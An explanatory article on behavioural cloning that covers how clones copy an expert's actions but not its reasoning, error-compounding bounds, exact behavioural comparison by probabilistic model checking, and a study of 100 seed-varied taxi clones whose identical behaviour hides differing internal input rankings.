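# Behavioural cloning and the internal mechanisms it leaves undetermined

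## What does behavioural cloning copy from an expert?

Behavioural cloning trains a controller by example. An expert, either a person or another program, performs a task while a computer records each situation and the expert's action. A learning algorithm then fits a rule that predicts the action from the situation, and the controller uses that rule to choose its own actions. This is the simplest form of imitation learning, the family of methods that learn from demonstrations instead of from rewards or hand-written instructions. Engineers have used it on a van, on simulated aircraft and cranes, and on robots.

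Behavioural cloning copies the expert's choices. The recording does not contain the expert's reasons for them, and training requires only that the resulting controller, called the clone, make the same choices, however it arrives at them. Two neural networks trained on the same recording can therefore act alike in every situation tested and still work differently inside. Whether that matters depends on the kind of difference and on whether the controller will ever meet a situation in which the difference changes its behaviour.

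### States, actions and policies

Researchers usually describe the setting as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions and, for every state s and action a, the probabilities P(s′ | s, a) of moving to each next state s′. "Markov" means these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. Most MDPs also include a reward for good outcomes, but behavioural cloning doesn't use it.

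For a delivery cart in a corridor, the state might consist of the cart's distance from the left wall, the position of a painted guide line under its camera, its speed and its distance to the nearest obstacle. Its actions might be to steer left, go straight or steer right. A policy is a rule for choosing an action based on the state, and π(a | s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s.

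A neural network policy takes the state as a list of numbers and passes it through layers of hidden units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. The last layer gives a probability for each action. Training adjusts the weights in those sums. The pattern of activity across the hidden units for a given state is the network's representation of that state. When the policy runs, it can either sample an action from the probabilities or always take the most probable one.

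The expert dataset is a list of pairs, (s₁, a₁) to (s_N, a_N), each holding a state and the action the expert took there. Making such a list discards a lot of information. Bratko (1997), in *Qualitative Reconstruction of Control Skill*, objected that the usual procedure treats a recording as an unordered set, although human operators nearly always act on recent history too, and on a current goal that no instrument measures. Bain and Sammut (2001), in *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning*, describe recordings of people flying a simulated aircraft. These pilots need at least a second to respond to something sudden, and they often prepare a response before the event. The right state to pair with each action is the one the pilot was responding to, but the log does not record which state that was, so the experimenters had to use the state from a fixed time earlier instead.

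### The training objective

Training searches for weights, written θ, that make the expert's recorded actions probable. The usual objective is to minimise

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log π_θ(aᵢ | sᵢ)

which is the average, over all N pairs, of minus the logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to the expert's action. garage's *Behavioral Cloning*, a documentation page for a machine-learning toolkit, puts the same aim the other way round, as maximising the likelihood of the demonstrated actions.

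Suppose the expert steered left in some state, and the network gives left a probability of 0.7, straight 0.2 and right 0.1. The loss for this state-action pair is −ln 0.7, or about 0.36. If the probability of left were 0.1, the loss would be about 2.30, and at 0.95 it would be about 0.05. The loss depends only on the probability of left, so splitting the remaining 0.3 evenly between straight and right would not change it.

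Training then lowers the loss in small steps. The last layer produces a raw score for each action, and a standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities. The slope of the loss with respect to each score is the action's probability, minus one if the expert took that action. Here the slopes are −0.3 for left, +0.2 for straight and +0.1 for right, so a step down the slope raises the score for left and lowers the other two. The training program carries these three numbers back through the layers to calculate an adjustment for every weight, and they are all that the expert's example contributes at that step. Many different settings of the weights would produce the same scores and therefore the same loss.

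No term in L(θ) refers to how the expert chose the action or to the clone's hidden units. Practitioners sometimes add terms such as a bonus for spreading probability across actions or a penalty on large weights. The weight penalty favours networks with smaller weights, but weight size has no particular connection to the expert's reasoning.

A clone may not copy even the expert's actions exactly. If the expert met one state ten times, steering left eight times and going straight twice, the average loss over those ten pairs is lowest when the policy gives left a probability of 0.8 and straight 0.2. A clone that always takes the most probable action will then steer left every time. Michie and Camacho (1994), in *Building symbolic representations of intuitive real-time skills from performance data*, report a similar "clean-up" effect with a different kind of learning program. Autopilots cloned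 from a person flew a simulated F-16 under tighter control than the person had. Bain and Sammut also found the effect, and suggested that their program had pruned away the examples in which the pilot was inconsistent or inattentive.

### What the random seed sets

Several networks can fit the data equally well, and the objective does not determine which of them training produces. That depends on other factors, including chance. A computer's random numbers normally come from a deterministic generator, which starts from a number called the random seed. Repeating a training run with the same seed, data, code and hardware will usually produce the same network.

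The seed fixes the network's initial weights, which are usually small random numbers, and the order in which training goes through the recorded pairs. It also fixes any other random choices in training, such as which hidden units dropout, if used, switches off at each step. The cloning routine in the open-source library `imitation` takes a random-number generator as an explicit argument.

If two clones of the same dataset differ and only the random seed has changed, the difference comes from training, not from the expert. This is why it was useful for Gross, Betten and Spieker to clone 100 policies from a single dataset in December 2025.

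When a developer starts from a network pretrained on other data, every run begins with the same pretrained weights. The seed then affects only the order of the data, the sampling noise and the initial weights of any new layers. The resulting clones may have similar internal mechanisms simply because they started from the same network, so comparing them across seeds can understate how much the expert's data leaves undetermined.

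### Actions, function and mechanism

When people say that two policies are "the same", they may mean any of three things, and the corridor cart can keep them apart.

Suppose the guide line always runs one metre from the left wall in the building where the expert drove. One clone steers by the line and another by its distance from the wall. The two steer identically in every state the expert recorded and every state either clone reaches in that building, so their *actions on visited states* match. If both carts are moved to a building where the line bends away from the wall towards a loading bay, the first clone will turn with the line while the second keeps following the wall.

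The two clones therefore differ in their *input-output function*, which is the output for every possible input, including inputs that never arise in the building where they trained. The output includes the probability of each action, so a policy that gives left a probability of 0.7 and one that gives it 0.95 are different functions, even though a cart that always takes the most probable action will move the same way under either.

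*Mechanism* means the steps by which the network gets from input to output: which inputs it uses, what it computes on the way and what it stores. If the cart has a brake, one clone might compute the distance it would cover in two seconds at its current speed, and brake when that exceeds the distance to the obstacle. Another might divide the distance to the obstacle by the speed to get a time, and brake when that is below two seconds. The two rules agree for every positive speed, so no test based only on inputs and outputs can distinguish these mechanisms.

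Two policies with the same mechanism compute the same function, and policies that compute the same function take the same actions. Neither implication holds in reverse. A test drive gives evidence about actions on visited states, so any conclusion about the function or the mechanism needs further argument. The line-follower and the wall-follower compute different functions and may act differently in the next building, but the two braking rules differ only in mechanism and will always act the same unless someone alters them.

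### The first clones, and whether they explained the expert

Histories of behavioural cloning often begin with Pomerleau's 1988 paper *ALVINN*, which describes a small neural network that steered a converted Chevy van at Carnegie Mellon University. The network took in a camera image of 30 by 32 points and a coarser image from a laser range finder. These inputs fed 29 hidden units, which fed 45 output units, each representing a different sharpness of turn. The network drove the van along a 400-metre path through woods at half a metre per second.

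The 1988 network trained on 1,200 computer-generated road images, each paired with the turn that would bring the van to the middle of the road seven metres ahead. It was not yet strictly a clone, since learning from a human driver was planned for later. Pomerleau (1990) reported in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* that the network could learn to drive from a person at the wheel in under five minutes. The 1988 paper had already warned that a clone would need examples of recovering from errors as well as examples of accurate driving, because its own errors can take it to positions a good driver never reaches.

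Pomerleau also examined the network's hidden units. After training on roads of one width, a typical unit responded to one to three whole roads at different positions. After training on roads of many widths, a typical unit responded to a single road edge. The difference came from the training data, so it isn't evidence about random seeds, but it showed early on that networks can solve the same task in quite different ways internally. Pomerleau also found that the weights from the range finder followed a sensible pattern and contributed to the choice of direction. Yet when he replaced the range image with a constant, obstacle-free one, the driving got no noticeably worse. Someone who looked only at the weights could have overestimated how much the van needed that sensor to follow a road.

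The name comes from a separate line of work, which avoided neural networks. Bratko credits the phrase "behavioural cloning" to Donald Michie in 1993. According to Sammut's *Automatic construction of reactive control systems using symbolic machine learning* (1996), Michie, Bain and Hayes-Michie gave the first demonstration in 1990, on the task of balancing a pole. In a follow-up that Sammut and three colleagues published in 1992, three people each flew a simulated aircraft 30 times, which yielded about 90,000 recorded events. A learning program turned these into decision trees (nested if-then tests), with a separate tree for each of four controls in each of seven stages of the flight. The team built a separate autopilot from each pilot's data because people can fly the same plan in different ways. For example, one pilot may hold altitude with the throttle and another by pitching the nose up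 and down.

These researchers did hope to explain the expert. Skilled operators often cannot say how they do what they do, and the researchers hoped that readable rules would describe it. Michie and Camacho called clones symbolic representations of "subcognitive" behaviours, meaning skills that a person uses without conscious access to them. As late as 2000, Michie wrote in *Discovery as Collaboration* that the 1990 work had extracted transparent "behavioural profiles" from a fast skill, though a profile of behaviour need not explain what produces it. Sammut was more cautious. He wrote that explicit rules might shed light on a skill, but that the rules for flying and crane control did not always match human intuition. He left neural networks out of his review because their output is often hard to interpret. Bain and Sammut reported that one cloned landing procedure took 8,542 lines of program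 code. They also noted that such clones contained no representation of a goal and could fail entirely outside the range of their training data.

Bratko checked most thoroughly whether a clone works the way its expert does. A student, Andrej Zalar, learned to balance a simulated pole on a moving cart, and a learning program then built a compact controller from two of his recorded runs. The controller balanced the pole well, but it reversed its push about five times as often as Zalar, who typically kept pushing in one direction for five to eight time steps. In this it resembled a textbook control formula. Bratko concluded that the successful clone gave no good insight into the mechanism of the operator's skill. When he reduced the same two runs to signs (pole leaning left or right, turning left or right) and added the previous push as an input, the program produced a quite different decision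 tree, which read much more like a strategy a person might follow. Because the clone's actions visibly differed from Zalar's, this is not a pure case of the same behaviour produced by a different mechanism. It does show that a controller can be short, readable and good at the task without describing how the expert does it.

Robot builders now train far larger policies on demonstrations. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) surveys vision-language-action policies, which connect camera images and plain-language instructions to a robot's movements, and lists demonstrations collected across many robots among the sources of training experience. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) includes imitation learning among its core techniques and describes a shift towards single models that map sensor readings directly to actions, which increasingly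 blurs the boundaries between perception, planning and control. This shift leaves engineers fewer intermediate results to inspect. According to *Physical AI*, a learned skill can still fail when the task, the surroundings or the robot's body differs from those in training.

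## How can two policies be shown to behave identically?

To claim that two clones differ only internally, one must first show that they behave the same. Low prediction error is the most readily available evidence, but it isn't enough because developers measure it on states the expert visited. A clone's own mistakes can lead it to other states, as Pomerleau warned in 1988. The recording has no examples from those states, so the clone's next action is more likely to be wrong too.

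### How prediction errors add up

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that a clone's losses can grow with the square of the length of the task. Let T be the number of steps, and let ε be the probability that the clone's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the states the expert visits. If each step costs between 0 and 1, and J is a policy's expected total cost, then

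J(clone) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, informally derive a bound on a clone's expected loss over T steps. If the clone errs with probability ε at each step, its first error comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). Suppose it never recovers and so loses all T − t + 1 steps from t onwards. Weighting each loss by its probability and summing over t gives at most T²ε.

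A clone that agrees with the expert 99.9% of the time has an ε of 0.001. On a 100-step task, the sum is about 4.9 lost steps on average. On a 1,000-step task it is about 368, so making the task ten times as long leads to about 75 times as many lost steps.

This is a worst case, although Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that some problems do show quadratic growth. Rajaraman and colleagues note that in Ross and Bagnell's own example, a learner that had seen a single expert run would copy the expert perfectly. The example therefore shows how much a policy with error ε can lose, not that learning from recordings must produce such a policy. Rajaraman and colleagues also proved that for any learning method there is some task, with |S| states and N expert runs to learn from, on which the method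 falls short of the expert by at least a constant times |S|T²/N.

Most mistakes in a corridor can be corrected. Ross and colleagues write u for the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the clone has error rate ε on the states it visits itself, its extra cost is at most uTε. An expert can straighten a cart within a few steps, so u stays small however long the corridor is. If a mistake is irreversible, u can be as large as T, which makes the bound T²ε again.

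To use this better bound, a developer needs the clone to have a low error on the states it reaches itself, which the expert's recordings may not include. Ross and colleagues' algorithm, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), collects these states. The developer trains a first clone on the recordings and lets it drive. The expert then gives the right action for every state the clone reached, the developer adds these pairs to the dataset, and a new clone trains on all of it. The developer repeats this cycle and keeps the policy that does best in validation. In early rounds the expert can do some of the driving, because a poor first clone would otherwise fill the dataset with states that a better one never reaches.

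After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the policies has an extra cost of at most uTε plus a constant, where ε is now the error of the best single policy over all the rounds. The proof assumes unlimited runs in each round, an expert who answers on demand and a strongly convex loss function (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point). A neural network's loss generally doesn't have this shape. DAgger did well in practice on a kart-racing game and Super Mario Bros. In the worst case, though, querying the expert does not improve on Rajaraman and colleagues' limit, because some states may never come up in any run and the learner has to guess what to do there.

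In 2024 Foster, Block and Misra reached a more favourable conclusion about plain cloning. They analysed the logarithmic loss, which most developers already minimise, over whole runs instead of counting separate mistakes. A clone that gives high probability to the expert's entire sequence of actions is unlikely to depart from it at any point, so its performance need not worsen as tasks get longer. This result requires that the total reward for a run stay within a fixed range regardless of its length, that the set of policies under consideration not become more complex as tasks get longer, and that this set include the expert's policy.

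### Continuous actions

The logarithmic-loss result also depends on actions being discrete. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, explain that both this result and the older T²ε bound require the clone to match the expert's actions exactly, with high probability. That is feasible when the choice is between left, straight and right. If the action is a steering angle, a clone will almost never choose exactly the expert's angle, so we can only require the two angles to be close.

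A close match guarantees much less than an exact one. Simchowitz and colleagues consider a deterministic expert whose actions vary smoothly with the state. They also assume that the system is stable, meaning that the effect of a small push dies away exponentially, both when the expert is in control and when nobody is. Even then, on some tasks the clone's error in use exceeds its error on the expert's states by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. This holds for any method that learns only from recordings and produces a smooth policy that is either deterministic or has the same randomness in every state.

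The proof uses two systems, each with its own expert. Each expert would destabilise the other's system, and the learner cannot tell from the recordings which system it is facing. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems but would not imitate either expert. A learner that imitates the expert destabilises one of the two systems, where its small errors grow exponentially. In a simulation of such a system, random commands gave larger errors than the learned policies at first, but these errors did not accumulate and ended up smaller.

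The theorem has exceptions. Plain cloning works if the expert's runs are spread widely enough around the usual path. Policies can also do better if their randomness varies with the state or if they use action chunking. In action chunking, the controller predicts several actions from one observation and carries them all out before observing again. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) proves that, when the system is stable, fairly short chunks are enough to stop the error from growing with the length of the task. Simchowitz and colleagues show that when the system is unstable, no method that learns from recordings alone can avoid exponential growth in the error.

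Almost all large robot policies now use chunking, but perhaps partly for another reason. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, tested chunking on 90 simulated manipulation tasks, each with 50 human demonstrations. They could predict a person's action better from the robot's observation ten steps earlier than from its current one, which fits the reaction delays that Bain and Sammut described in pilots. A policy that chose one action at a time from an old observation did as well as chunking or better. Neither kind of policy chooses its action from the current state alone, which complicates the exact comparison of behaviour described below.

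### Equal loss, different behaviour

These bounds limit how badly a clone can do, but in experiments the loss is often a poor guide even to which of two clones will do better. In *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, Park and Levine (2026) trained policies for a simulated robot arm on demonstrations from a script they had designed to move much as people do. On two tasks, the validation loss, measured on demonstrations held back from training, reached its minimum and then kept rising. The success rate generally did not fall, and by the end of training it was substantially higher than when the loss was lowest. Stopping training at the lowest loss, a common practice, would have produced a worse policy.

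In another experiment, Park and Levine gave four policies the same information but scaled the inputs differently, for example by multiplying the position coordinates by ten. The policies had almost the same training and validation losses, but their success rates differed greatly. Park and Levine then compared each policy's actions in the states it reached when it ran with the actions the script would have chosen there. The error in these states differed between the policies and tracked success better than the validation error did. A shortage of data cannot explain the gap, because they had generated fresh demonstrations throughout training. It is less clear why success can improve as the validation loss rises. They suggest that an overfitted policy stays among familiar states because it closely follows the nearest recorded motion, but they have only indirect evidence for this.

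A single training update can change a clone's behaviour a great deal. In *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, Block, Foster and colleagues (2023) cloned a controller for a simulated walking robot under easy conditions, with plenty of data, no randomness in the simulator and a neural-network expert that the clone could represent. Over runs of 1,000 steps, the reward swung widely from one update to the next, while the loss hardly moved. Averaging the weights over many updates removed most of the swings. Two clones with the same loss may therefore walk quite differently. Block and colleagues could not use the loss to pick out the good ones, and clones have to be compared by running them.

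### What trial runs can show

The obvious way to show that two clones behave identically is to run both many times. Suppose a clone completes n independent runs without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule for samples of more than 30 to surgeons who report complication rates of zero.

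A hundred clean runs therefore leave room for a failure rate of about 3%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs. The rule also assumes that the runs are independent and start from conditions typical of the controller's actual use. A hundred runs in one dry corridor do not bound the failure rate on a wet floor. When many clones are tested, some will also look perfect by luck. If 100 clones each fail on 3% of runs, about five should complete 100 runs without a failure.

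Two clones can have equal success rates but behave differently, as when two carts reach the loading dock by different routes. A better test than comparing success rates is to let one clone drive and, at every state it reaches, record what the other would have done. A run counts as a failure if their actions ever differ. After 100 runs without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the clones' actions would differ in at most about 3% of runs. The test can't rule out rare states in which they differ.

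### Computing the behaviour exactly

If the environment has a finite number of states and its transition probabilities are known, a computer can find every state that a clone could reach. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) used this approach to compare their 100 clones in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*. (The Rashomon effect is the existence of models that fit the same data equally well but work differently inside.) They ran the comparison with COOL-MC, a tool that Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022) built on Storm, a program for probabilistic model checking. The user gives COOL-MC a trained policy, a description of the environment as an MDP, and a property to check.

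COOL-MC starts from the initial state and queries the policy for its action there. It records every next state that the action can lead to in the MDP, along with its probability. It then does the same for each of those states, skipping any that it has already visited or that are irrelevant to the property. When no new states are left, the recorded states and probabilities form the policy's induced Markov chain, which contains no choices because the policy determines the action in each state.

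Storm then checks the property, which the user writes in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. For example, "reach the goal with probability 1" is written P₌₁(F goal), where F means "at some future point". Storm can also calculate the probability of reaching the goal.

Suppose the corridor has four states, and the cart can go forward or turn. Its wheels sometimes slip at the start, and a slope halfway along sometimes rolls it back. Turning takes it into a side bay, where a wall blocks the way forward.

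| State | Forward leads to | Turn leads to | Clone 1 | Clone 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Middle (0.9), Start (0.1) | Bay (1) | forward | forward |
| Middle | Dock (0.8), Start (0.2) | Bay (1) | forward | forward |
| Dock | Dock (1) | Dock (1) | forward | forward |
| Bay | Bay (1) | Start (1) | turn | forward |

The two clones choose different actions in the bay. To build the chain for clone 1, COOL-MC begins at Start, where the clone goes forward, and records a move to Middle with probability 0.9 and a return to Start with probability 0.1. The clone goes forward again from Middle, which adds a move to Dock with probability 0.8 and a move to Start with probability 0.2. The cart stays in place at Dock, so there are no new states to explore, and COOL-MC never queries the clone in the bay. The same queries to clone 2 give the same answers, so the two chains are identical.

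To check the property, let x be the probability of eventually reaching the dock from Start and y the probability from Middle. The transitions give x = 0.9y + 0.1x and y = 0.8 + 0.2x. The first equation simplifies to x = y, and the second then gives x = 1. Any particular run may take a long time, but this calculation shows that both clones are certain to reach the dock eventually, which no number of trial runs could establish.

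This calculation assumes that each clone always takes its most probable action. If the clones sample their actions instead, the probability of moving from s to s′ is a sum over the possible actions:

P_π(s′ | s) = Σₐ π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a)

If both clones turn with probability 0.05 at Start and otherwise act as in the table, either cart can enter the bay. Clone 1 comes back out and still reaches the dock with probability 1, but clone 2 never leaves, so its probability of reaching the dock falls to about 0.93. Whether the clones behave identically therefore depends on how their operators run them.

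In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Gross and Spieker (2024) found a more extreme case in a simplified version of the Atari game Crazy Climber. A policy's probability of being hit by a falling object was 0 when they followed only its most probable actions, but 1 when they included every action it might sample.

### What identical chains leave open

The comparison is only as accurate as the model of the environment. COOL-MC lets users train a policy in one simulator and verify it in a separately written formal model, and the tool does not assume or check that the two agree. If the real slope can also roll the cart into the bay, the chains in the example are wrong, and the disagreement they leave out matters.

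The model also has to fit in memory. In 2022 Gross and colleagues tested a game in which an agent must avoid two moving obstacles on a 10-by-10 grid. The full MDP had more than a million states and almost 119 million transitions, too many for Storm on a laptop with 8 GB of memory. Fixing the policy cut the transitions to 29 million, which fit, but building the chain took 52 minutes. The check failed on a 12-by-12 grid. The size of the neural network hardly matters, because COOL-MC uses only its outputs.

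The method also requires discrete states and actions, and a policy that chooses each action based only on the current state. A chunking policy does not meet the last condition. One could fix this by including the current chunk's remaining actions in the state, but that multiplies the number of states to explore.

COOL-MC leaves out states that are irrelevant to the property, so two identical chains are identical only with respect to that property. If the property concerns reaching the dock, the comparison does not cover what the carts do after they arrive. The taxi clones in the 2025 study, for example, matched exactly on a task of five jobs but diverged when they had to complete more.

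Two clones can also take different actions and still have the same chain. In the table, going forward and turning both leave the cart at the dock, so a clone that turned there would produce the same transitions as one that went forward. Gross and colleagues define their effect in terms of policies that select the same action in every relevant state and "thereby" produce identical chains. That inference is sound, but identical chains don't imply identical actions, because the chain their algorithm builds stores the transitions without the actions. If the choice of action matters in itself, perhaps because turning on the spot wears out the tyres, the comparison should record the actions too.

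Computer scientists have an older and more flexible way to say that two systems behave alike, called bisimulation. It uses labels on the states, such as "dock" or "collision", to represent everything an observer can see. Two states are bisimilar if they have the same labels and the same total probability of moving into each group of bisimilar states. For example, if a pillar divides the corridor, one clone could pass it on the left and another on the right, with the same chance of slipping. If only the dock has a label, the two systems are bisimilar, but their induced chains differ because the carts pass through different states. Identical chains are always bisimilar, so comparing chains is the stricter test. Gross and colleagues add that bisimulation does not address whether two policies were trained on the same data or how they differ inside, both of which matter for their purpose.

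### Controllers with continuous inputs

When a controller takes in exact distances and angles, no program can check its states one by one. Verification tools for neural networks instead check whole regions of inputs at once. Their standard test case is ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to avoid another aircraft. Its designers modelled these encounters as an MDP and computed a large table of scores for five possible instructions: carry on, turn weakly left or right, or turn strongly left or right. The table took up more than two gigabytes, a lot for an aircraft's computer, so in 2016 Kyle Julian and colleagues trained neural networks to approximate it.

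The version that most researchers study consists of 45 networks, each with 300 hidden units and five inputs, including the distance and direction of the other aircraft. The networks were trained much like behavioural clones, with the table as the expert, but they learned to reproduce its scores for all five instructions rather than only its choices. The table lists scores only at the points of a grid, so a network that matched it at every point could still give a bad instruction between them.

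In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex, a solver that can also check the inputs between tested points. Each hidden unit in the ACAS Xu networks outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and zero otherwise. Once one of these two cases is fixed for every unit, the network reduces to a linear function, which is easy to analyse exactly. With 300 units there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, so the solver splits a unit into its two cases only when it has to, and rules out large numbers of combinations together. The user states a property, for instance that the network must not advise carrying on when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The solver either proves that the property holds throughout a region of inputs or finds an input that violates it. Katz and colleagues proved many properties of the networks, found violations of others and ran out of time on a few.

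The same approach can compare two clones. A solver searches for an input on which the two networks prefer different actions. If it proves that there is none, the clones agree everywhere in the region, including in states that neither would ever reach. This is a stronger result than identical chains, but proving it takes a lot of computation. The general-purpose verifier α,β-CROWN, which won the field's annual competition every year from 2021 to 2024, mainly computes bounds on a network's outputs and divides up the regions where the bounds are too loose. In 2025 Samuel Teuber and colleagues published VeryDiff, which directly tracks the difference between two networks through their layers. On pairs consisting of a network and a pruned copy, it was often hundreds of times faster than α,β-CROWN. VeryDiff's main guarantee covers only the inputs on which the first network is confident of its answer.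 Pruned copies also keep many of the original's weights, whereas clones from different seeds need not resemble each other unit by unit, so they are probably harder to compare.

These checks cover only the networks. To show where an aircraft will end up, the verifier has to combine the network with a model of how the aircraft moves. Gross and Spieker describe several methods that do this, by Edoardo Bacci, David Parker and others, which group continuous states into a finite number of regions and calculate safe bounds for each. One can prove that a network will keep a system within a safe region indefinitely, but Gross and Spieker note that such methods scale poorly to networks with many layers and units.

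Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran analysed the ACAS Xu networks in this way in 2022. They made generous assumptions, including perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows every instruction immediately and an intruder that flies in a straight line. They still found encounters in which the networks steered the aircraft into a collision.

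## What happened when 100 policies were trained on one expert dataset?

Two clones with identical induced Markov chains may still differ internally. In December 2025, Gross and colleagues looked for such clones by training 100 policies on one dataset, changing only the random seed, and grouping them by their chains. The largest group contained 82 clones that behaved identically, but ranking the inputs by how strongly each network's output responded to them produced many different orders. When the researchers lengthened the task, five clones that had been indistinguishable began to fail at different points.

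### Breiman's Rashomon effect

The idea behind the study comes from statistics. Breiman (2001) named the Rashomon effect after the film *Rashomon*, in which four witnesses to a crime report the same facts in court but tell very different stories. Breiman's simplest example is predicting a quantity from five of 30 variables. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and usually many of the resulting equations come within 1% of the lowest error. Breiman illustrates this with three equations. Only one variable appears in more than one of them, so each equation implies a different account of which variables matter.

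Breiman had also tried a similar experiment to the 2025 one. He trained a small neural network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, each time from new random weights, and found 32 distinct solutions. All had about the same test error, but each gave a different picture of the data. He suggested combining many competing models as one remedy. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) pointed out in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* that this may only replace the ambiguity between models with an ambiguity between combinations of models, because many different combinations may also fit the data well.

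D'Amour (2021), in *Revisiting Rashomon*, credits Fisher and colleagues with the term "Rashomon set" for a collection of such models. If L(f) is the loss of a model f, and L* is the lowest loss that any model of the same kind achieves, the Rashomon set for a tolerance ε is

R_ε = { f : L(f) ≤ L* + ε }

*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition, and *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin and colleagues, 2024) describes the set similarly. Models in the set only need to be about equally good overall, so they can disagree about individual cases. Apicella and colleagues trained groups of 100 networks that differed only in the random choices made during training. One test used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. For up to about half of the test images,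 at least two of the near-equally accurate networks gave different labels.

Three months before the taxi study, Spieker, Betten and three other researchers applied this looser definition to driving in *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025). They trained sets of models to predict driving actions and found that explanations of the same predictions differed greatly between models with similar accuracy.

For policies, Gross and colleagues replaced "about equally good" with a much stricter requirement. Two policies trained on the same dataset exhibit the Rashomon effect, for a given MDP and property, if

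1. their induced Markov chains are identical, and
2. δ(π₁) ≠ δ(π₂), where δ is some measure of internal structure that the researcher chooses.

A Rashomon set is then a group of policies in which every pair meets both conditions. Two clones with the same chain and the same internal measurement cannot both belong to it, whereas the usual definition allows near-duplicates. One can therefore assemble many different Rashomon sets from the 82 clones by taking at most one clone for each value of δ.

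Gross and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of δ affects which policies qualify. It can even determine the result in advance. If δ were the list of all the network's weights, practically any two seeds with identical chains would qualify, whereas none of the pairs in their published table would qualify if δ were only the name of the most important input.

### The taxi and its expert

The task in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) is a simulated taxi service on a five-by-five grid with a gas station. Every action outside the station uses one unit of fuel, and leaving the station refills the tank to ten units. The run ends if the tank is empty. The first job alone uses a full tank, so the taxi will soon run out of fuel unless it refuels at the right times.

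The policy receives ten whole numbers as inputs. Six are coordinates, two each for the taxi, the passenger's location and the passenger's destination. The other four are the fuel level, whether a passenger is on board, how many jobs the taxi has done and whether the run has ended. There are six actions: drive north, east, south or west, pick up a passenger, and drop one off. The first passenger always has the same location and destination. Later passengers appear randomly at one of four fixed locations and have random destinations.

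The expert was an optimal policy for completing five jobs, computed by the program Storm. Gross and colleagues recorded its action in every state of the MDP, including states that the policy would never enter. The dataset probably held about 32,000 examples, an estimate based on published state counts. In 2022 Gross and colleagues counted 8,576 states for a two-job version, and Gross's later counts for two and three jobs differ by 7,936. Adding 7,936 for each of eight further jobs gives 72,064, exactly the size that the 2025 study reports for its largest model. By the same arithmetic, the five-job model has 32,384 states.

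This setting excludes several common causes of cloning error. The expert is consistent, the policy observes the full state, and the dataset covers every state a clone could reach. Any mistake on the five-job task must therefore occur in a state whose correct action was in the training data.

### Ten kinds of behaviour

Gross and colleagues built each clone's induced Markov chain for the five-job property, and the 100 clones fell into ten classes, each with a different chain. The largest class contained 82 clones, all of which complete the five jobs with probability 1. Of the 18 clones in the other nine classes, some never complete five jobs and others do so with a probability between 0 and 1.

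Even though the dataset had an example for every state, 18 of the 100 seeds produced a clone that could fail. A clone that copied the expert's action in every state it reached would have had the same chain as the expert, and so the same perfect record. Each of the 18 must therefore have departed from the expert's action in at least one reachable state.

To look inside the 82 policies, the researchers used saliency maps, a gradient-based form of feature attribution. The gradient of a network's output with respect to one input is the rate at which the output changes when that input changes very slightly and the others stay the same. If raising the fuel level by 0.01 raises the score for "north" by 0.03, the gradient for fuel is 3. The researchers calculated gradient-based scores for all ten inputs in every state of the dataset and aggregated them into one overall score per input. (A common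 way to aggregate is to average the absolute values of the gradients.) They then ranked the inputs from 1, the most important, to 10.

Three of the published rankings look like this:

| Input | Policy 15 | Policy 1 | Policy 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run has ended ("done") | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fuel | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Taxi x | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Taxi y | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Passenger on board | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Jobs done | 7 | 6 | 8 |
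| Passenger location x | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Passenger location y | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Destination x | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| Destination y | 6 | 9 | 7 |

To save space, Gross and colleagues list only the policies that share a ranking with at least one other policy. They list 21, which have nine rankings between them. If the list is complete, each of the other 61 clones has a unique ranking, so the 82 clones with identical behaviour have 70 different rankings. The researchers conclude that the Rashomon effect exists in sequential decision-making, which is true by their definition.

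### How different are the rankings?

Under the definition, any difference in ranking counts as a difference in internal structure. Policies 4 and 15 are a Rashomon pair even though they rank eight inputs identically and only swap the taxi's x and y coordinates between third and fourth place. Gross and colleagues do not measure how much the rankings differ overall, but their table allows a rough calculation.

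Spearman's rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and 0 on average for unrelated ones. For n inputs it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

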